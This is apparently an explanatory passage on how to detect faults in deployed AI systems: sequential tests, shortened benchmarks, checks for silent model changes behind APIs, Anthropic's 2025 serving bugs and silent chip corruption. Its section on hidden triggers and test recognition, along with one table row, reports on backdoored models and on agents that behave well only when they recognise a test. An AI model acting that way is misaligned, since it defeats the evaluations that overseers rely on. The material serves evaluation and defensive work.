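In all of these calculations the operator fixes the number of trials in advance, although the faults in a badly broken system may be obvious within minutes. The operator can't keep checking the results and stop when they seem significant, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%.

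The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War, for inspecting manufactured goods. In his sequential probability ratio test, the operator chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. After each trial, the operator divides the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate by their probability under the acceptable rate. The operator flags the system if this ratio rises above (1 − β)/α and passes it if the ratio falls below β/(1 − α), where α is the tolerated chance of flagging an acceptable system and β is the tolerated chance of passing an unacceptable one.

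Suppose the shop can tolerate 1% of refunds failing but not 5%, and sets both α and β at 5%. The limits are then 19 and 1/19. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 5, because failures are five times as likely at the higher rate, and each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The test flags the agent if two of the first eight trials fail, or three of the first 48. With no failures, the agent passes after 72 trials. A single failure before then delays the pass to trial 112.

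A fixed-size test with the same error rates would take 181 trials and allow up to four failures. Wald's test needs roughly 110 trials on average if the true failure rate is 1% and roughly 80 if it is 5%. It can run longer than the fixed-size test when the true rate is between the two, so an operator with only an afternoon for testing should also set a maximum number of trials and decide what to do if the test reaches it. The trials must be in random order, because if all the bank-card refunds come first, the test may stop before it tries a gift-card refund.

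Newer methods extend the idea to cases where the operator cannot name two exact rates. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through betting. A gambler bets against the hypothesis that the system is sound, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the system is sound, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a fault, no matter how often the operator looked at the results. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies sequential testing to the evaluation of AI models and reports that the savings often outweigh the added computation from repeated calculations.

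### Shortened benchmarks

Researchers have also tried to get more information from each question. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 selected questions could stand in for the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

They began with records of which questions 395 earlier models had answered correctly, and used the records from three-quarters of those models to choose questions for the small test. One way to choose is to group questions that the same models tended to get right, take one question from each group and weight it by the size of the group. A question from a group of 300 then counts 300 times as much as a question that is alone in its group.

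Their preferred version uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and university examinations. In one common form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The researchers estimate the values for the questions from the old records. They then estimate a new model's ability from its 100 answers and use the formula to predict its results on the remaining questions. tinyBenchmarks allows for several kinds of ability. Estimated scores were within about two points of the full score on average, and on MMLU the error was almost never more than four points. If the 100 questions were chosen at random, the score of a model with 70% accuracy would typically be off by nearly four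 points.

An average error of two points is good enough for ranking models that differ widely, but poor for detecting a three-point drop between two versions, because both scores have an error. The errors may partly cancel if the versions are very similar, but an operator investigating a possible fault can't assume that they will.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses the questions during the test, as some computerized exams do. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The method picks the question that gives the most information about the model's ability. Under the formula above, this information is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a correct answer, and it is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Testing can stop once the estimate is precise enough,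 which in one example took from about 20 questions to more than 80, depending on how far the model's training had progressed.

Their method also avoided mislabeled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive set. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same rule to choose questions for safety tests.

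However, both methods assume that new models succeed and fail in much the same pattern as old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per model. They first drew the old and new models at random from the same pool, then used the weaker half as the old models and the top 30% as the new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

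| Method | New models similar to the old | New models better than the old |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| The tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, with a prediction learned from old models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The same kind of prediction, corrected for its errors on the questions asked | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Of these four methods, the one that did best on familiar models was by far the worst on unfamiliar ones. The plain average barely changed, because it doesn't use earlier models' results. The last method kept a small advantage. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then adjusts for how wrong those predictions were on the 50 questions the model answered. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) likewise found that new models often don't follow the pattern of earlier ones, and proposes choosing different questions for each model. Bowyer,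 Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved the predictions by choosing informative questions that overlap little with one another. Their method also learns from earlier models' results, and it works poorly when there are very few earlier models.

A broken model may well depart further from the pattern in the old records than the better models that Zhang and colleagues studied. Those records come from models that worked normally and failed mostly on harder questions. A fault in serving or in the harness can cause failures on easy and hard questions alike, or only on those with long inputs. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones correctly.

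Suppose a bug garbles every question that contains a table, and these make up 5% of a benchmark. A random set of 100 questions will include about five of them, and will include at least one more than 99% of the time. A selected set may include none if earlier models handled questions with tables no differently from the rest. An adaptive test can also miss faults because it gives a strong model mostly hard questions, while a failure on an easy one is often the clearest sign that something has broken. The test favors hard questions because one that the model should get right 95% of the time provides less than a fifth of the information of an equally discriminating one at 50%.

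Kübler and colleagues' method of shortening tests is better suited to comparing versions but has a related weakness. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness, and dropped the 5,604 on which its result never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 86 to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused. That is a worthwhile trade-off for detecting slight losses of precision, but the dropped questions include all those that the model reliably got right, and a rapid check after an incident should keep some of them.

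A shortened test that reproduces the overall score can still miss a change in part of that score. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), which examined several ways to make bias tests more efficient, argues that evaluators should check every conclusion they plan to draw from the test, including results for particular groups of people. For a rapid check, a random sample of ordinary requests is usually the safer starting point, because its margin of error does not depend on how earlier models behaved.

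## Detecting that a model behind a service has changed

Detecting that a model has changed often takes a much smaller test than measuring its accuracy. The test compares the model's responses to a few fixed prompts with the reference version's recorded responses to the same prompts. Some of these tests cost less than a dollar a year to run every hour.

These checks are most useful to people who rent a model from another company. The furniture shop can't see the weights behind its agent, and the company that serves the model may have moved it to other chips, replaced it, or quantized it (stored its weights at lower precision to save money). An operator that has just released an update already knows that the model is different, so it mainly needs these checks after changes that should make no difference, such as a move to new servers.

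### Why identical requests get different answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, so comparing a new answer with a saved one can falsely suggest that the model has changed. This can happen even at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

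The model had not changed. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the rounding errors described in the previous section, which can change which words a model produces. With software that kept the rounding the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Nearly all commercial services have this variation, so a check has to compare many responses from each version and test whether they differ more than responses from an unchanged model normally do.

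### Comparing samples of output

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the reference version and from the service. They measure the similarity *k* of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two sets:

MMD = average *k*(*y*, *y*′) + average *k*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average *k*(*y*, *z*)

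Here *y* and *y*′ are different answers from the reference version, *z* and *z*′ are different answers from the service, and the answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. The first two terms measure how similar answers are within each set, and the last measures how similar they are between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, so the MMD is close to zero.

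Suppose the answers are single words, and the reference version returns "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service now returns each half the time. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two service answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 50% of the time. The MMD is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18.

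Two small samples from an unchanged model will also differ somewhat. To estimate how much, the operator can mix the two sets of answers to each prompt, split them at random and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. Flagging the service only if the original MMD exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

At that rate, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test caught the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning, or further training, more than half the time after 42 training steps. It could do this even when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia, so an operator may not need to guess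 which subjects a change has affected.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular company, that were supposed to serve Meta's openly published Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them and cost less than $1 per audit. Some were as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model would have been. But this distance, measured by the MMD, is only a rough guide to lost quality. On a set of programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between two versions.

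### Tracking the probabilities of the first token

An operator who sees only a sampled token learns just which word the model picked. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain much more information. If an update lowers the chance of a particular word from 62% to 60%, an operator who sees only the words would need more than 9,000 answers from each version to detect the change with the error rates used in the previous section. With the probabilities, the operator might need only a few answers, if the probabilities are steady enough across repeated requests.

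Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this ten times for each version. Rounding makes the returned values fluctuate, so they average the log probability of each token and calculate

*S* = (1/*m*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two versions and *m* is the number of different tokens returned. If a response leaves out one of these tokens, they fill the gap with the lowest value in that response. They then shuffle the responses between the versions, as in the MMD test, to see how large *S* gets by chance.

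The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models and compared methods by AUC, the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Tracking probabilities scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 for a year of hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The MMD test scored 0.670 and would cost $146, while a test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332. Probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, but changes were harder to detect when made with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that moves the weights much less.

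The team then tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months, comparing each day's responses with those of the day before. They reported a change only if *S* was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, almost all in models with published weights, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 detections were false alarms. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. At least one of the detected changes was probably harmless, because the service returned different text for the tokens but the probabilities stayed the same.

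The method's main weakness is that it needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

### Prompts on which the model is nearly undecided

Some of the same researchers found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are nearly tied. A model gives each token a score. If only two tokens matter, with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, then at temperature *T* the chance of picking the first is

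*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*T*))

Suppose the temperature *T* is 0.01 and a small update raises the first token's score by 0.03. If the two tokens were tied before the update, the chance of picking the first rises from 50% to 95%, which a few samples will often reveal. If the first token was already ahead by 1, the model picks it practically every time before and after the update, and no realistic number of samples would reveal a difference.

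Each answer carries *P*(1 − *P*)/*T*² of information about a small shift in the scores. If the tokens are tied, *P*(1 − *P*) stays at 1/4 as the temperature *T* falls, so the information grows without limit. If they are not tied, *P*(1 − *P*) shrinks much faster than *T*², so the information falls toward zero.

Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and variation between batches make near-ties behave like ties. To find these near-ties, the researchers send a thousand or more very short prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and keep the prompts that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per prompt.

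The simplest rule is to flag the model if either set contains an answer missing from the other. With so few samples, this would raise too many false alarms. If an unchanged model is evenly split between two answers, three new samples will all be the same a quarter of the time. Taking ten samples would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The researchers instead average the size of the shift across the five prompts, which gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the MMD test scored 0.61.

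They found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, counting only changes that lasted at least four days, and found that eight endpoints had changed. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so the operator has to search for new ones after a replacement like this.

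| | Comparing outputs | First-token probabilities | Nearly undecided prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Log probabilities | Text, and control of the temperature |
| Hourly checks for a year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Smallest change detected | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | One step of fine-tuning | One step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87 |
| False alarms | 5% in trials, 1% per test in the audit | Depend on the threshold; unknown in commercial use | Depend on the threshold; unknown in commercial use |

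### Alarms with no change of model

The false-alarm rates in the table assume that the service has not changed, which is seldom true for long. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors endpoints with 800 very short requests at a time. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model, quantization and a switch of serving software at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a model served by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. For another model, almost every check of the provider DeepInfra in November raised an alarm, while checks of the developer's own service raised none.

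A hardware change may affect the quality of a model's answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with the same weights. An operator who gets an alarm after moving to new servers should therefore test answer quality before dismissing the alarm.

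Hidden system prompts can also trigger alarms. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts of different lengths to five small open models without changing the weights. The MMD test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. A system prompt consisting of a single space triggered it for three of the five models. Wang and colleagues propose checking which tool the model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs. This test flagged only one of the 15 combinations and still distinguished every pair of different models they tried.

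The other alarms were false if the operator only wants to know whether the provider swapped the model. But the shop might also want to know that its provider had added instructions, because those instructions could change what customers are told.

Operators can reduce false alarms by allowing for the settings that honest providers use, but they then miss more real changes. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated the MMD test this way and found that, with 200 requests, the test could no longer detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. The paper's own method adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, then counts individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to generate. It flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time and usually detected the 10% substitution, for under $0.16 per audit. But the operator needs the claimed model's weights, and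 in one setup the method never detected a provider substituting the previous release.

Frequent checking adds false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated the common practice of testing each new result at the 5% level without correcting for earlier tests. This raised a false alarm in 67% of the unchanged series in one dataset and 75% in another. A sequential betting method, like those described in the previous section, raised one in 3%.

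### Faults that these checks miss

Operators who hold the model's weights can run a stricter check. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the service's answers through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random numbers the service used to pick its tokens. More than 98% of the tokens then match, and the rest show how far the service has departed from the trusted copy. The method detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens.

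Even this check can miss small faults when it has to tolerate ordinary differences between chips. For one of three models, it could not reliably detect a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. It also missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, though it could detect this change when the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the service.

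Intermittent faults are even harder to detect with only a few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 24 independent hourly requests would have had about an 18% chance of including an affected one. Even then, one unusual response in 24 might not have moved the average enough to raise an alarm.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also spot unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the MMD test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, cautions that passing does not prove that a reseller serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

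For an operator investigating an incident, the larger gap is often that these checks don't cover the harness, the software and instructions around the model. If the shop sends its test prompts straight to the model, it will get the same responses as before even if an engineer has broken the refund software or deleted half of the agent's instructions. The shop could send one set of prompts directly to the model and another through the whole agent. If only the second set's results have changed since the last run, the shop should look for the cause in its own software first.

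## Hidden faults that lie outside what a quick check tests

A test that goes straight to the model can't reveal a fault in the harness. A quick check can miss a latent fault because it leaves out a condition, as this test leaves out the harness, or for at least five other reasons, and several reasons may apply to the same fault.

| Why the check misses the fault | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
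| It affects few requests | A routing error that reaches 0.8% of requests | Many more requests, sent from many accounts |
| It needs a condition that the test lacks | A double refund when a customer has paid partly by gift card | Cases drawn from real use, with varied conditions |
| Another component masks it | A workaround that hides a fault in a compiler | New tests whenever engineers remove a workaround |
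| The model recovers from the mistake | A programming agent that writes a faulty line, sees an error message and corrects it | Counting mistakes along the way as well as final results |
| Nobody has written a test for the property | Sycophancy in OpenAI's update of April 2025 | Open-ended trials by experts, and users' complaints |
| The model behaves differently when it recognizes a test | An agent that follows the rules only in artificial-looking scenarios | Test cases that closely resemble real use |

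Running the same test more often helps mainly with faults that affect few requests.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

The faults Anthropic found in its servers in 2025 escaped detection in most of these ways. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs.

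| Bug | Began | Models affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault in choosing the next token | 26 August | Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

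The routing error rose from 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests after the traffic change of 29 August, and the worst hour came two days later. These shares greatly understate how many users the error affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Programmers send a lot of messages, and even at a steady 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent messages has a 30% chance that at least one will be misrouted.

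The rate also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below one request in 250,000 on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. An engineer who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

The compiler fault was older than the August update. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's code calculated the probability of each possible next token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could identify different ones, and the most probable token was sometimes left out of consideration. The workaround of December 2024 dealt with this at a temperature of 0. It also hid the faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens until engineers removed the workaround.

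That shortcut could work on one request and fail on the next, even with the same prompt. The result depended on which operations ran before and after the shortcut, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer who turned them on to investigate could make the failure disappear.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Its benchmarks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a programming agent puts a stray Thai character in its code, it may get an error message and correct the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would count this as a success, even though a user would have waited longer.

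The average score also hides faults that affect few requests. Suppose misrouted requests fail 20 percentage points more often than others and make up 0.8% of the total. The average score then falls by only 0.16 percentage points. If 2% of results change between the two versions, the paired test described earlier would need about 61,000 questions to detect that drop.

Spot checks involve too few requests to find such a rare fault reliably, and an engineer who saw a failure might not have been able to reproduce it. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't explain in detail why the canary releases failed. Perhaps too few of the users who got each change met the conditions that triggered the fault, or their results weren't noticeably worse than everyone else's. A canary release also helps little if engineers are watching the wrong change. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately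 connect them with the seemingly routine change in how it distributed traffic. Its privacy rules made the search harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic also announced a recovery too early. *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, reported on 9 September that the company had found and resolved two bugs. Three days later, after users had reported problems with Opus 3, the company added that one of the bugs also affected that model. According to the postmortem, the routing fix finished rolling out on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and on 18 September on Amazon's. Engineers never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, which was sensible given how easily the fault could disappear under examination.

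Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also planned better tools for investigating users' complaints while protecting their privacy. The character test is useful but catches only one symptom. Continuous tests on the live service should catch a wider range of faults, including routing errors, if they take the same path as users' requests. They did not prevent the company's harness faults in spring 2026.

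### Serving software that fails without an error message

Similar faults are common in the open-source software that many other operators use. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. In each case the software returned worse or inconsistent answers without any error message. The most common symptom was text that looked reasonable but scored lower on benchmarks.

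One of these errors cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When an engineer asked the faulty version for the total price of a food order, it priced the sandwiches, chips and cookies correctly but added them up to $100 instead of $29. Developers spent months looking for the cause. The software had limited every layer of the model to a short stretch of text, when only some layers should have had that limit.

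A short benchmark can easily detect a drop of this size if someone runs it on the right configuration. Of the 17 errors that Gu and colleagues reproduced for their main experiment, at least four appeared when the software divided the model among several chips. An operator who tested the same model on a single chip could have missed them.

To find the cause of such an error, the researchers' system compares intermediate results from the faulty program with those from a trusted one. It has to allow for ordinary rounding, so it also runs the trusted program at high precision and calculates, for each component of the model,

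error ratio = distance of the suspect result from the high-precision result ÷ distance of the trusted program's ordinary result from the high-precision result

Sound components had ratios close to 1, with 99% below about 1.4, while faulty components had ratios of at least 3.1. Because an error in one layer affects every later one, the system looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. It ranked the faulty component in its top three 80% of the time on the first attempt and cost about $30 per case. But an engineer must already be able to reproduce the failure and have a trusted program for comparison. The method is also poorly suited to faulty hardware and to errors that depend on the timing of several requests.

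### Processors that silently compute wrong results

A defective chip can give wrong answers even when the software is perfect. Engineers call this silent data corruption when there is no crash or error message. At Meta, one processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database.

Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, put the rate of silent data corruption at about one device in a thousand. Whether a defective chip makes a mistake can depend on the numbers it is processing, its voltage and temperature, and its age. In their example, a chip multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gets 3 times 4 wrong, so only a test of 3 times 4 would expose the fault. In one experiment, they ran the same sequence of calculations on a device every day, and it gave correct results for six months and then failed.

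The team used about three years of data to compare two ways of testing Meta's machines. Fleetscanner runs relatively long tests on machines that are out of service for maintenance, while Ripple runs very short tests alongside a machine's normal work.

| | Ripple, during normal work | Fleetscanner, offline |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | About 0.04 seconds | About 1 minute |
| Number of tests | 2.5 billion a month | 68 million in total |
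| Share of detected faults that it found | 77% | 93% |
| Share that only it found | 7% | 23% |
| Time to find the 70% that both could find | About 15 days | About 6 months |

Short tests found most of the faults much sooner, but nearly a quarter appeared only in the longer offline tests. The longer tests missed some faults that appeared only when a processor switched rapidly between test instructions and ordinary work, because they run without interruption. The figures cover one family of processor defects. The percentages count only faults that at least one method found, so the true sensitivity of both methods is lower by an unknown amount.

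By 2025 the offline tests reached every machine within 45 to 60 days, according to Meta (2025). The company had also added a method that looks for software errors that cluster on one core, or computing unit, of a processor. This method needs no tests, and it outperformed the test-based methods by 41%.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports how Google found defective machines of one widely used type. A few days of testing before the machines began work found 12% of them, and later tests found 29%. Clues such as repeated crashes on one core exposed another 49%, and checks built into important services caught the remaining 10%. These shares don't rank the methods, because each method could find only the machines that earlier ones had missed. They do show that passing a few days of initial tests is weak evidence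 that a machine is sound.

Tests can also seem more thorough than they are. Mitra and colleagues describe several occasions when their tests found fewer and fewer defective chips, which suggested that few remained, until further testing found many more. Even a known fault can be hard to reproduce. Manufacturers could find nothing wrong with 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned to them, although some of these may have been sound chips from a faulty group.

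In Google's tests, the median processor among those known to silently corrupt data gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours of checking. If errors occurred randomly at that rate, a full day of testing would have about a 2% chance of catching one. Real errors are less evenly spread because they tend to recur when a processor repeats the same work under the same conditions.

### Faulty chips in AI training and serving

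Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, so even rare defects matter. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from clusters at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Only a quarter had shown the fault in tests before deployment, and 40% first showed it after about a year. A processor that passes a thorough inspection on arrival may therefore need to be inspected again later.

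Three standard stress tests found only 20%, 30% and 37.5% of the defective processors that the company had confirmed. A method like Meta's, which looks for clusters of software errors, found 17.5%. The team's own system found all of them by replaying the exact training work that had gone wrong, with the same data, and comparing the results across machines. That result somewhat overstates the system's performance, because the company also used replay to confirm which processors were defective. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into training, the system detected 91% of them.

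In one incident, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved point. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, jumped in the first two runs but not in the third or fourth. It jumped again in the fifth and sixth, at different points in training than before. An engineer who had stopped after the fourth run might have concluded that the problem was gone.

Some of ByteDance's defective processors failed on every replay, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million. As with Anthropic's compiler fault, monitoring the processors closely could also hide the problem. Recording intermediate results in detail lowered the error rate on two processors, possibly because it changed their timing.

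Google used a quicker form of replay while training the models described in *Gemini 2.5*. Its system immediately repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. Google could usually identify a failing chip within minutes, whereas on earlier runs this had sometimes taken many hours. However, the system catches corruption only if it disturbs the measurements that trigger a replay. This is a limitation because, as *TrainSDC* (2026) explains, corruption can stay hidden while lowering the quality of the finished model, and the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful.

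When a model is serving users, a defective chip may affect only a small share of requests, much as Anthropic's routing error did. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and an operator divides each copy of its model among 32 chips, about 3% of the copies will include a defective chip, and many of those copies' answers may still be correct. A check of ten copies has only a 27% chance of including at least one affected copy. Meta warns that errors from defective chips can affect thousands of users and get past rules meant to protect privacy. An operator who suspects a hardware fault should record which machine handled each failed request and replay the request on that machine and on others.

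### Hidden triggers and test recognition

Someone who can alter a model's training can make it behave normally except under a chosen condition. Such models can pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes, because the evaluations don't create that condition. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites evidence that about 250 altered training documents are enough to implant this behavior in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detection methods tested could detect a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but two did little better than chance on a complex one, which the paper's own method detected almost perfectly. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an auditor examined 36 outputs at a time and could not reliably tell whether a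 model had a hidden rule. But it named the correct trigger in nine of ten attempts on the altered model, and in none on an unaltered one.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a common programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often models recognize tests, because they may do so without mentioning it. The effect on behavior varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing the internal signs of recognition made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to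 misbehave in some scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. Agents can also mistake real systems for part of a cybersecurity exercise. The furniture shop can make its tests harder to recognize by basing them on real customers' requests, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

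## Small changes that pass one by one and add up

Suppose an operator accepts a new release if it scores no more than one percentage point below the previous one. If ten releases in a row each lose half a point, all ten pass, and the system ends up five points worse. The decline goes unnoticed because each release is compared only with the one before it, as happened when the furniture shop shortened its agent's instructions over a summer.

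### Moving and fixed reference versions

Scores also vary by chance. Suppose the operator tests each release and the one before it on the same 1,000 questions, and 10% of the results change between them. The measured difference then has a standard error of one point. If the operator rejects a release only when the drop is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the measured drop must be about two points or more. A release that loses half a point would be rejected only 7% of the time, and if ten releases in a row each lose half a point, there is a 47% chance that all ten pass. Comparing the tenth release with the version from before the first would show a total loss of about five points. Even if 20% of the results had changed by then, the test would detect that drop 94% of the time.

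Rejecting one release avoids that release's half-point loss, but the earlier losses remain because they are already part of the reference version.

It makes sense to compare a release with the previous one because users would otherwise keep the previous version. The two also differ in only a few ways, so the cause of a drop is easier to find. The operator can also compare each release with a fixed older version and set a separate limit for the total loss. With a limit of one point per release and two points overall, the fifth release in the example would fail, provided the test is large enough to measure the difference.

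To make this comparison, the operator has to keep the old version working, including its weights, harness and instructions. That may be impossible with a rented model, because the provider can withdraw it.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Drug regulators have worried about the same problem since at least 1992. When an effective treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so companies sometimes compare a new drug with an existing one in a non-inferiority trial. The new drug passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss of effectiveness larger than a margin fixed in advance. A slightly weaker drug may be worth approving if it is safer or easier to take. But if each approved drug becomes the comparator for the next, small losses could add up until a new drug works no better than a placebo, a problem researchers call biocreep.

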